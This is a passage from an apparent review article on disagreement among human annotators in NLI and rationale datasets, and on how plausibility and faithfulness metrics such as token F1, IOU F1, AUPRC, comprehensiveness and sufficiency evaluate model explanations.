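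In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits due to this view. Some annotators asked whether the following was large. One thought "most pundits" must be a lot of people, while another pointed out that it could mean two out of three. Other annotators asked whether his view on air strikes was the reason for his following. An annotator judging the size of the following has reason to mark "most" and "very large", while one judging the reason for it has reason to mark "due to".

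Jiang and colleagues found annotators treating different questions as the point of the sentence in 28 of the 122 pairs. Only six explanations, from three pairs, showed that the annotator had misread the text. This strongly supports human label variation, at least among carefully chosen workers. It does not show how common variation is in general, because earlier annotators had already disagreed on 110 of the pairs. However, the new annotators also varied on the other 12, where the original five had all agreed, and gave legitimate reasons for the new labels.

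In about 13% of the pairs, annotators gave the same label for clearly different reasons. In one pair, the premise is a complaint that everything looks dead in winter, and the hypothesis is that the speaker is sick of summer. Two annotators chose "contradiction", one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead plants in winter probably loves summer. If they marked the words behind their reasons, the first would need to mark "winter" and "summer", and the second "dead". Comparing only annotators who agree on a label would therefore remove only some of the disagreement over evidence.

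*Agree, Disagree, Explain* examines the link between reasons and labels more systematically. It sorts the explanations from LiveNLI and another dataset, VariErr, into the eight reasoning categories of the LiTEx taxonomy, such as inferring something from background knowledge or noting that the premise does not mention something. Two annotators who used the same category tended to agree on the label, but agreement on the label was a less reliable sign that they had used the same category.

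Part of this asymmetry follows from the categories. There are eight kinds of reasoning but only three labels, and explanations that something is unmentioned mostly go with "neutral", so the kind of reasoning is usually a better predictor of the label than the label is of the reasoning. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for this effect. The result still shows that agreement on labels is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning drives the choice of label.

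Some pairs appear in both datasets, and the analysis compares eight annotators on one of them. In the premise, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four annotators from LiveNLI chose "contradiction", while three of the four from VariErr chose "neutral", so a majority vote would have given a different answer depending on which four people took part.

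Two of the LiveNLI annotators also gave much the same reason for different labels. Both noted that the premise did not indicate whether the hunches were realistic. One concluded that the hypothesis could be true or false, and the other that it was false. They seem to have understood the premise the same way but interpreted the label differently, so clearer instructions might have led them to choose the same label.

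If annotators disagree because the text leaves something out, more information should reduce their disagreement. Riedler and colleagues' comparison of captions with photographs partly tests this. They used 225 statements originally labeled "neutral", with five annotators for each. With photographs, disagreement decreased on 63 statements and increased on 85, with no clear change on average.

The annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. In the caption task, their mean confidence on a six-point scale was 5.4 for unanimous statements and 4.7 for those that split them three to two. These figures make it less likely that most of the disagreement came from guessing, although people can be confident and wrong.

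On the statements where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, Riedler and colleagues found 157 pairs of explanations that kept the label but changed the reason, and 234 that kept both. The reason therefore changed in 40% of the same-label pairs whose reasons the researchers could classify. Each pair comes from one person, so differences between people cannot explain these changes.

### Separating errors from variation

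The most direct way to find mistakes is to ask annotators whether they stand by their answers. Most research of this kind is about labels and written explanations, so it applies only indirectly to the words annotators mark as evidence.

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain every label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

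Some of the errors were obvious slips. For a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator's explanation for a label was that the speaker did not understand, which seems to belong to a different item. All four annotators rejected it, including the person who wrote it. Another case was less clear. The premise is that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" and later rejected that answer, but two of the other three found it reasonable. It still counts as an error under the rule.

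| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose own author still accepted them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

These results partly support both camps. Of the 878 different labels that items received, 129 were errors, so a majority vote would have been right to discard some minority answers. But the items still averaged 1.5 labels after the errors were removed. The rise in agreement to 0.69 is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because removing answers that other annotators reject would increase agreement even if those answers were all defensible. The self-check avoids this problem, but the annotators had just read one another's explanations, so some may have changed their minds without having made a mistake.

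Asking annotators to repeat the task without seeing other answers gives a cleaner comparison. If they disagree with one another but each repeats their earlier answers, the disagreement is probably stable. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each scored 60 images a second time. The correlation between an annotator's first and second scores averaged 0.788, which was higher than the correlation between annotators. Some of the differences between annotators were therefore stable, and some were no larger than one person's inconsistency.

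In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective texts were and later rated 250 of them again. The correlation between the two annotators' second scores was 0.678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Their original differences were evidently not very stable. However, the 250 texts were chosen to include some on which they had disagreed strongly, and large differences tend to shrink on a second rating anyway.

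An annotator can be undecided between two reasonable answers and choose differently on different days. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment a function in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert repeated the task so that each myth was annotated three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions were not (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such orderly shifts alongside fairly stable boundaries, and unfamiliarity does not explain them because the expert had designed the categories. The study had only one reader, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

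A statistical model can try to estimate several causes at once. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and divide its error into three parts:

ε = β + ρ + σ

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency to make errors, and σ is noise from momentary causes such as tiredness. A fourth term, δ, accounts for human label variation by representing a particular annotator's stable interpretation of a particular item. If β dominates, it makes sense to assume one correct answer and clarify the difficult items, but if δ is large, a majority vote discards real information.

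Chew and colleagues applied the model to VariErr and concluded that the dataset fits the assumption of human label variation better than the assumption of a single truth. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the standard deviation was larger across items (0.74) than across annotators (0.30). When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, it was far larger across annotators (1.19) than across items (0.05). They take the second result as a sign of stable individual differences.

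Those differences may reflect strictness more than interpretation. In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues modelled whether one annotator would accept another's explanation and estimated how much of the variation came from each source.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How readily the judge accepts explanations | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of judge and author | 0.23 |
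| How acceptable the author's explanations are | 0.02 |

The four annotators' explanations were about equally acceptable, but the annotators differed greatly in how readily they accepted explanations, and a strict judge will also reject more of their own. The pairing of writer and judge is the best sign of shared interpretations, since it shows whether certain people consistently accept each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues had said that, in a clear case of individual truths, the variance between pairings would be much larger than the variance between items, but it is only a quarter as large. In addition, four of the 16 pairings are annotators judging their own explanations. The results fit a mixture of difficult items and personal differences better than either alone. Chew and colleagues call them evidence for human label variation, not proof, because annotators might also agree if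 they share a misleading shortcut.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for personal patterns in the same dataset by training a classifier to identify which of the four annotators had written a label and explanation. To reduce the influence of the topic, they converted each text into a vector and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the vector for the original pair of sentences. The classifier was right about 57% of the time when given one annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person. A second dataset, on whether sentences are paraphrases, gave similar results.

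These patterns are too stable to be random noise, which counts against treating all disagreement as carelessness. But the classifier could use any difference between the annotators, including writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used words such as "might" more often. Style features alone identified who wrote a single annotation 50% of the time. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* comes closer to measuring differences in reasoning. One annotator in LiveNLI drew on background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%.

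Neither result shows that the personal patterns are legitimate. An annotator who always stopped reading halfway through would also be easy to recognise.

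## Plausibility: agreement with human-marked evidence

When an annotator marks evidence in a consistent but odd way, anyone who scores a model's rationale has to decide whether those marks belong in the reference. The score usually measures plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what people would accept or mark as the evidence. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of twelve criteria. Sun (2026) still describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for plausibility.

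### How the overlap scores work

Suppose a model labels the invented film review positive and its rationale is "left" and "smiling". The rationale omits "superb", the only word that A, B and C all marked.

Token F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

C marked "superb", "left" and "smiling", so the model's precision against C is 2/2, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 0.8. Its F1 against A or B is 0, because neither marked any word that the model marked. F1 also penalises marking everything. A model that marked all 13 words would have perfect recall against A but an F1 of only 0.14.

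Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words in both rationales divided by the number in either. The model's rationale and C's share two words out of three, so their IOU is 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues base a score called IOU F1 on spans, or unbroken runs of words. They count two spans as a match if their IOU exceeds 0.5, then calculate F1 from the matches. C's rationale has two spans, "superb" and "left smiling". The model's only span matches the second, which gives a precision of 1/1, a recall of 1/2 and an IOU F1 of 0.67.

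Other researchers use the same name for a different calculation. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compares whole rationales, giving each text a score of 1 if IOU is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model scores 1 against C. But against the five words marked by at least one of A, B and C, its IOU is 2/5, so it scores 0, while the span version still gives 0.67. Muscato and colleagues describe the threshold in their main text, but the formula in their appendix is algebraically the same as token F1. They report different values for the two scores, so they presumably used the threshold.

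Because of the threshold, IOU F1 can miss a lot of partial agreement. For whole rationales, an IOU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67, so a model with a token F1 of 0.6 on every text would have an IOU F1 of 0. The two scores can also rank models differently. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words and then classifies the text from those words alone. The version trained on human rationales had a higher IOU F1 than the version trained only on labels (0.124 against 0.012) but a lower token F1 (0.285 against 0.322). This could happen if the label-only version selected more of the right words, but as scattered words rather than whole phrases.

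Both scores need a fixed set of words, but some attribution methods give every word a score. Researchers can then avoid choosing a cut-off by calculating the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They start with the highest-scoring word, add the others in order, and calculate precision and recall at each step. Suppose the model's top five words, in order, are "smiling", "left", "superb", "acting" and the "is" before "superb". C marked exactly the first three, so AUPRC against C is 1. A marked only the third, where precision is 1/3, so AUPRC against A is 0.33.

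AUPRC is hard to interpret without a random baseline. On CoS-E, where annotators marked a large share of each short question, DeYoung and colleagues found that random scores had an AUPRC of 0.594. Attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, had 0.606, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, had only 0.544. On the much longer articles in Evidence Inference, attention had 0.506 and random scores had 0.014. Attention therefore beat the random baseline by much more on Evidence Inference, even though its AUPRC was lower there.

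### How to combine annotators

The choice of reference matters at least as much as the choice of score. In this table, the model's rationale is always "left" and "smiling", and AUPRC uses the word order above.

| Reference | Words in the reference | Token F1 | IOU | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | superb | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | acting, is, superb | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| C | superb, left, smiling | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
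| Majority | superb | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Union | acting, is, superb, left, smiling | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1 |

A majority vote drops any word that only one person marked, on the assumption that it is probably not evidence. This removes careless marks but also redundant evidence. If A had marked only "superb", B only "acting" and C only "smiling", the majority rationale would be empty, even though each had found a reason to call the review positive.

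Using the union, which keeps every word that anyone marked, means assuming that none of the marks are mistakes. A "The" that an annotator marked carelessly stays in the reference. The union also works best for models that are meant to mark all the evidence. For example, the model's rationale has an F1 of only 0.57 because it contains just two words, even though both are in the union.

Another option is to score the model against each annotator and take the average, which is 0.27 here. This treats the annotators as equally good but makes a perfect score impossible when they disagree. The highest possible average here is 0.67, which a model would get by marking only "superb". The annotators' F1 scores against one another average 0.44, which is a fairer comparison for the model than a perfect score of 1.

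If several rationales can be valid, it makes more sense to score the model against whichever annotator matches best, as Chiang and Lee did. The model's F1 is 0.8 by this rule. However, adding annotators can raise the score but never lower it, so results from datasets with different numbers of annotators are not comparable. Also, if one careless worker marked only "The", a model that did the same would get a perfect score, so researchers need to remove bad annotations first.

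A soft rationale keeps the disagreement by weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it. "Superb" gets a weight of 1 and the other four words get 1/3 each. The model's two words carry 29% of the total weight. But a weight of 1/3 means that one person in three marked the word, not that the word is a third as important as "superb". C may have thought "smiling" was the best evidence in the review. The weights also don't show that the same person marked "left" and "smiling".

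### Whether models match some groups better than others

If annotators differ in stable ways, a reference could represent some groups' reasons better than others'. Jakobsen and colleagues looked for such differences among crowd workers from three ethnic groups (Black/African American, Latino/Hispanic and White/Caucasian) and two age groups (below 36 and above 37). They analysed 7,458 annotations by 744 people, who each annotated about ten items. Every item had one annotation from each of the six combinations of ethnicity and age.

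Jakobsen and colleagues had participants choose their own labels and then mark the evidence. They did not supply the labels because people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and because supplied labels might suit some groups' intuitions better than others'. They compared rationales only on items where all six groups had chosen the same label, which removed more than half of the items, probably including many of the most contested ones.

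| Dataset | Task | Items | Items with the same label from all groups | Token F1 between pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Sentiment of customer reviews | 480 | 209 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 263 | 152 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| CoS-E | Commonsense questions | 500 | 161 | 0.41 to 0.52 |

People from different groups often marked different words even when the label was the same. One CoS-E question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that someone could justify that answer with "people standing", "a line outside", or both.

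The differences between groups were small. Jakobsen and colleagues compared each group's rationales with those of randomly chosen people from the other groups, and average token F1 ranged from 0.54 for younger Black annotators to 0.58 for both white groups. They describe this as systematic disagreement between groups. However, each item had only one annotator per group, so the study cannot show whether two people from the same group would have agreed any better. On SST-2, each group had only 26 people, so a few unusual annotators could shift its average.

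They then compared the six groups with 16 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa. These models date from 2018 to 2021 and are much smaller than current chat models. They trained each model separately for each task and extracted rationales with two attribution methods. Attention Rollout combines attention weights across the model's layers, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance back from the output through the layers to the input words. For each group, they kept the top-scoring words up to the average share of the text that the group had marked.

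With LRP, average token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models align best with older and white annotators. In the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnic group in five of six comparisons. Jakobsen and colleagues found no large differences between groups on CoS-E.

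The age pattern may come from how much text each group marked. If an annotator marks 30% of the words and a method picks 30% at random, about 30% of its picks will be right, and token F1 will be about 0.3. Methods therefore score higher by chance against groups that mark more text. Jakobsen and colleagues report how much each group marked, and in all six comparisons the models agreed more with the group that marked more.

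| Dataset | Ethnic group | Marked by older annotators | Marked by younger annotators | Better match with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | Older |
| DynaSent | Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | Older |
| DynaSent | White | 34.7% | 29.1% | Older |
| SST-2 | Black | 32.1% | 25.1% | Older |
| SST-2 | Latino | 30.7% | 27.8% | Older |
| SST-2 | White | 29.1% | 32.7% | Younger |

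On CoS-E, the groups differed little in either alignment or length (31.9% to 34.1%). Across the three datasets, the groups that marked the most and the least differ by an average of 5.1 percentage points, which could by itself produce an F1 gap of about 0.05. This comparison is rough because the percentages cover all items, not only those with agreed labels. There may still be a real difference in whose reasons the models match, but a convincing test would subtract each group's chance score.

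The same arithmetic casts doubt on the overall result. Annotators marked about 30% of the text on average, so random selection would get a token F1 close to the models' 0.29. Either the models relied on very different words from people, or LRP was poor at finding the words the models relied on, and a plausibility score can't show which.

The measured effect of model size depended on the attribution method. On CoS-E, with the same models and human marks, larger models agreed less with the human marks when measured with Attention Rollout (a rank correlation of −0.4) but more when measured with LRP (0.5).

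### Training on different versions of the evidence

Muscato and colleagues tested ways of combining annotators' rationales by training models on the combined versions. The models were BERT, from 2018, and a Portuguese version of it. They used two hate speech datasets, HateXplain in English and HateBRXplain in Portuguese, whose annotators agreed only moderately on the evidence.

They compared two training methods. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the human rationale, then trains it on the labels. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains on rationales and labels at the same time, and penalises the model when its attention differs from the human marks. For both methods, the target rationale could be a majority ("hard") rationale, the union, a random selection of words, or a soft rationale. The model's attention weights were used as its own rationale.

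This table shows some of the results. The soft SRA models here use a loss based on KL divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions.

| Dataset | Method | Training target | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | MRP | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| HateXplain | MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| HateXplain | SRA | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
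| HateXplain | SRA | Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain | SRA | Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP | Soft | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Soft | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

A model's rank depends heavily on which score is used. Among the ten models that Muscato and colleagues list for HateXplain, MRP with majority rationales ranks ninth on IOU F1 but fourth on AUPRC. With the union as its target, MRP ranks fifth on IOU F1 and last on AUPRC. Among the nine models for HateBRXplain, soft MRP ranks second on IOU F1 and seventh on AUPRC, while SRA trained on the union ranks eighth on IOU F1 and third on AUPRC.

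Across the models, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 for HateXplain and 0.35 for HateBRXplain. These estimates are imprecise. With ten models, a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.6. The two scores may also use different references, because the appendix describes AUPRC as a comparison with soft rationales. The results show that the scores are not interchangeable, but not which part of the calculation makes them differ.

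Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft metrics favour softer rationales, but the evidence for plausibility is mixed. Soft SRA has the best token F1 and AUPRC on HateXplain, but SRA with majority rationales has the best result on all three scores on HateBRXplain. Most of the soft versions also used soft labels, so any improvement might come from the labels rather than the rationales.

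The smaller differences could also be chance. Muscato and colleagues trained with one fixed random seed, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs. The best IOU F1 on HateXplain belongs to a model trained on random rationales, which the paper describes only as randomly sampled tokens. These tokens may have come from the words that annotators marked. If they came from anywhere in the post, the result would be surprising, because the model would have been trained partly on noise.

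Training has a large effect on plausibility. On HateXplain, the models' accuracy ranged only from 0.659 to 0.704, but their IOU F1, which measures how well their attention matches human marks, ranged from 0.12 to 0.557.

### Whether human rationales are a good standard

The main argument for human rationales is that they can reveal when a model is right for the wrong reasons. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that work on graphs, cites the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. A model can get good results from accidental patterns in its training data. If its rationale for labelling a review positive is the word "I", the mismatch with A, B and C gives a researcher a reason to investigate. Jakobsen and colleagues add a fairness argument. They expect a model that is right for reasons that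 only some groups share to be less robust for other groups, although they did not test this.

A mismatch is a useful warning sign even when annotators disagree, as long as none of them marked the word in question. It is much weaker evidence when another annotator might have marked the word the model chose. A good match is weaker still as evidence of how the model works, because a plausible explanation can be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. *BAGEL* therefore objects to calling overlap with human rationales "accuracy", as earlier work had done.

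Human rationales also usually justify the correct label, which may not be the label the model chose. *UNIREX* (2021), a method for training models to give rationales, uses human marks as a cheap substitute for asking people about each of the model's predictions, and notes this limitation. If a model calls the film review negative and marks "thin", its overlap with A, B and C is 0, even though "thin" is the best available evidence for that wrong prediction. The score penalises the model for the wrong label and doesn't measure how good the explanation is.

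*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* mainly argues that matching people is the wrong goal for explanations. Human labels are a reasonable standard for a model's predictions because the model is supposed to give the same answers as people, but its explanations are supposed to describe how it reached those answers, which may not be how people would. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that people's prior knowledge about the evidence is independent of the model.

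The 2023 paper also argues that selecting explanation methods for plausibility can harm users, because a method chosen to produce convincing explanations will make some of the model's errors convincing. A better explanation would look reasonable when the model is right and strange when it is wrong. The paper proposes measuring how closely plausibility tracks the quality of the model's decision, instead of maximising plausibility. This would make better use of human judgment, although annotators would still have to agree on what looks strange.

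### Ratings and persuasive explanations

Researchers can avoid fixed references by showing people an explanation and asking them to rate it. A rater can then accept "left smiling" without having thought of it first. But ratings vary too. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate rationales from a model trained on HateXplain from 1 to 5. For one post mocking girls who join the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

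A persuasive text can also change what the rater finds plausible. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this with 100 questions from two commonsense datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. For each question, they took the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each. People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument against the correct answer, "bedroom", was that many people share their bedrooms.

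| Dataset | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA | Correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Ratings were between 0.63 and 1.12 points higher when people read an argument for the answer than when they read one against it. Correct answers also seemed to get lower ratings with an argument in favour than with no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the participants might also explain some of the drop. The comparison between arguments for and against avoids this problem because Palta and colleagues collected both sets of ratings themselves.

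The participants rated answers, not explanations, so the experiment does not directly measure how people judge a model's rationale, but it suggests that a fluent explanation can affect a rater's view of the answer it defends, even on commonsense questions. Using an LLM as the judge would not solve the problem, because when Palta and colleagues repeated the test with 17 language models, the arguments changed their ratings too. Arguments against the correct answer lowered the OpenAI models' average ratings by about 1.7 points on both datasets, more than they lowered people's.

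Raters may accept poor evidence because a model's explanation is persuasive. Annotators who mark evidence before seeing the explanation avoid this influence, but a fixed reference made from their marks can exclude valid evidence that they didn't choose.

The problem is greatest for explanations in ordinary language. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people sometimes judge language models' explanations to be better than crowd workers'. It argues that the models deserve credit for their skill in writing rationales, but that these judgments do not show that a model has identified the source of a decision. People can also give convincing reasons for choices they never made, as psychologists found when they secretly switched the outcomes of participants' choices.

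In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make two criticisms of how researchers evaluate the plausibility of explanations that language models write for their own answers. First, using a single human explanation reduces several valid perspectives to one standard, especially on subjective tasks such as hate speech detection. Second, researchers overlook expertise. For example, technical terms in a medical explanation might convince a patient even though a doctor would recognise them as nonsense.

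They recommend using several reference explanations and checking the metrics with subject experts. Both would help, but experts may not agree on a standard, as the two human rights lawyers in Xu and colleagues' study showed.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to measure actionability, or whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. A doctor could, for example, use a model's arguments for and against several diagnoses without treating them as a report of how the model works. This would make disagreement between annotators less of a problem, because two explanations could cite different evidence and both help the doctor. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that current tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for these models. If so, researchers could show in a trial that an explanation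 was useful, but they couldn't show that it was safe to use. Requiring faithfulness makes sense when the doctor needs to know why the model made a recommendation, but is less convincing when the doctor can check the arguments against the patient's records.

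## Faithfulness to the model: what removal tests measure

Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model and hide how it fails. Researchers usually test faithfulness on the model itself, by removing words from the input and recording how the output changes. These tests don't need annotators to mark evidence, but people still decide which words to remove, how many, and what the explanation is supposed to mean.

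### Why human rationales are not the standard

The usual argument for keeping human judgment out of these tests, from Jacovi and Goldberg, is that anyone who needs an explanation does not already understand the model's reasoning and so cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful. For the same reason, people cannot write correct explanations for others to use as a reference, so the argument rules out human rationales as well as ratings.

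Jacovi and Goldberg add that human rationales reflect what people think the model should do, so they are no guide to its mistakes. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights would look more sensible when the model was right, even though they would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

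The argument succeeds against using ratings or human rationales as the standard, but its premise is slightly too strong, because people sometimes understand part of the process. If a researcher trains a model on reviews in which one planted word always determines the label, they have good reason to expect the model to use that word and can check explanations against it. Annotators like A, B and C don't have this knowledge, because it comes from building the model rather than from reading reviews.

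Jacovi and Goldberg also examine the assumptions behind faithfulness tests. Removal tests assume that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others, and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, which fails when evidence is redundant. If either "superb" or "left smiling" is enough for a model to make its prediction, removing one at a time could suggest that neither mattered.

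### What people take an explanation to claim

Later the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that the requirement of faithfulness was itself "vague and incomplete". Its main example is a type of model in which a selector chooses some words from the text and a predictor assigns the label using only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because nothing else reached the predictor.

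Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such an explanation can still mislead. The selector could predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by choosing words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. They call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether the positions of the selected words carried such information, they trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier scored 69% for one model and 54% for another. The positions therefore contained information about the label, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't show the predictor used it.

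The selector could also base its decision on one word and pass a different word to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector uses "Iran" to classify the review as negative, then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor does use "disappointed", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the system had ignored "Iran".

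Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that an explanation should accurately describe the causal process behind the model's decision, and that this process should match the one people infer from the explanation. Someone who sees highlighted words might think that the model summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and then looked for supporting evidence. If the model selects words before it predicts, neither interpretation is guaranteed to be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the model instead predict from the full text, select some words, and then check that those words alone lead to the same label. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but not that they include everything the model used.

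Under the proposal, readers determine only what an explanation claims, and tests on the model determine whether the claim is true. But readers may disagree about what it claims. If a system highlights only "superb", one reader may take this to mean that the word was enough for a positive label, and another that nothing else mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg say that readers' expectations depend on the model, the task and the user, so the same highlight could be aligned for one reader and misaligned for the other.

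### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues use two removal scores in ERASER, which test different claims about a rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model assigns to label j given the full text x, where j is the label the model originally predicted, even if it was wrong. The model is also run on the text without the rationale, x∖r, and on the rationale alone, r. High comprehensiveness means that the probability of j fell when the rationale was removed. Low sufficiency means that the rationale alone kept the probability almost as high as the full text did. Either score can be negative if the probability rises with less text.

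Suppose a model gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and a researcher tests two possible rationales. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, smiling | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| superb | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 |

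"Left" and "smiling" are the more faithful rationale on both scores, although they have no overlap with the majority's rationale. A researcher who chose between the two by overlap would pick "superb", which this model hardly needed. The annotators were right that "superb" is good evidence that the review is positive, but the model relied mainly on other evidence.

DeYoung and colleagues found a similar contrast with real models. They scored the words in each text using attention weights, LIME and random numbers, then evaluated each set of scores against human rationales and with the removal tests. The model was the same within each dataset, so only the ranking of the words differed.

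| Dataset | Method | Agreement with human rationales (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movie Reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Movie Reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
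| MultiRC | Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did better than attention on both removal scores on all seven datasets, though attention agreed better with human rationales on five of them. LIME agreed better on the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore don't always conflict, but a method's score for one is a poor guide to its score for the other. On MultiRC, for example, attention's comprehensiveness was barely above that of random scores, even though it had the best agreement with human rationales.

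The comparison probably favors LIME. Removal tests measure how a model's predictions respond to changes in the input, and LIME, unlike attention weights, is designed to estimate roughly that. The results show that LIME is better at finding words whose removal affects these models, but this makes it more faithful only if the explanations are meant to identify such words.

### How many words to remove

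To calculate either score from a ranking of words, a researcher has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. The simpler version of DeYoung and colleagues' test uses the average length of the human rationales, so annotators affect the faithfulness score even though nobody compares the model's words with theirs. Chiang and Lee collected marks under different instructions, and depending on which marks set the length, the test could remove a fifth of each SST-2 review or nearly half of it for the same model and attribution method.

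DeYoung and colleagues also describe a version that avoids the problem. It removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the results. They used this version for the results above, so disagreement among annotators about length cannot explain the contrast between attention and LIME. Researchers still have to choose the percentages, and these ones suit long texts better than short ones. Rounded up, 1% and 5% of the 13-word film review are both one word.

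### How human rationales perform

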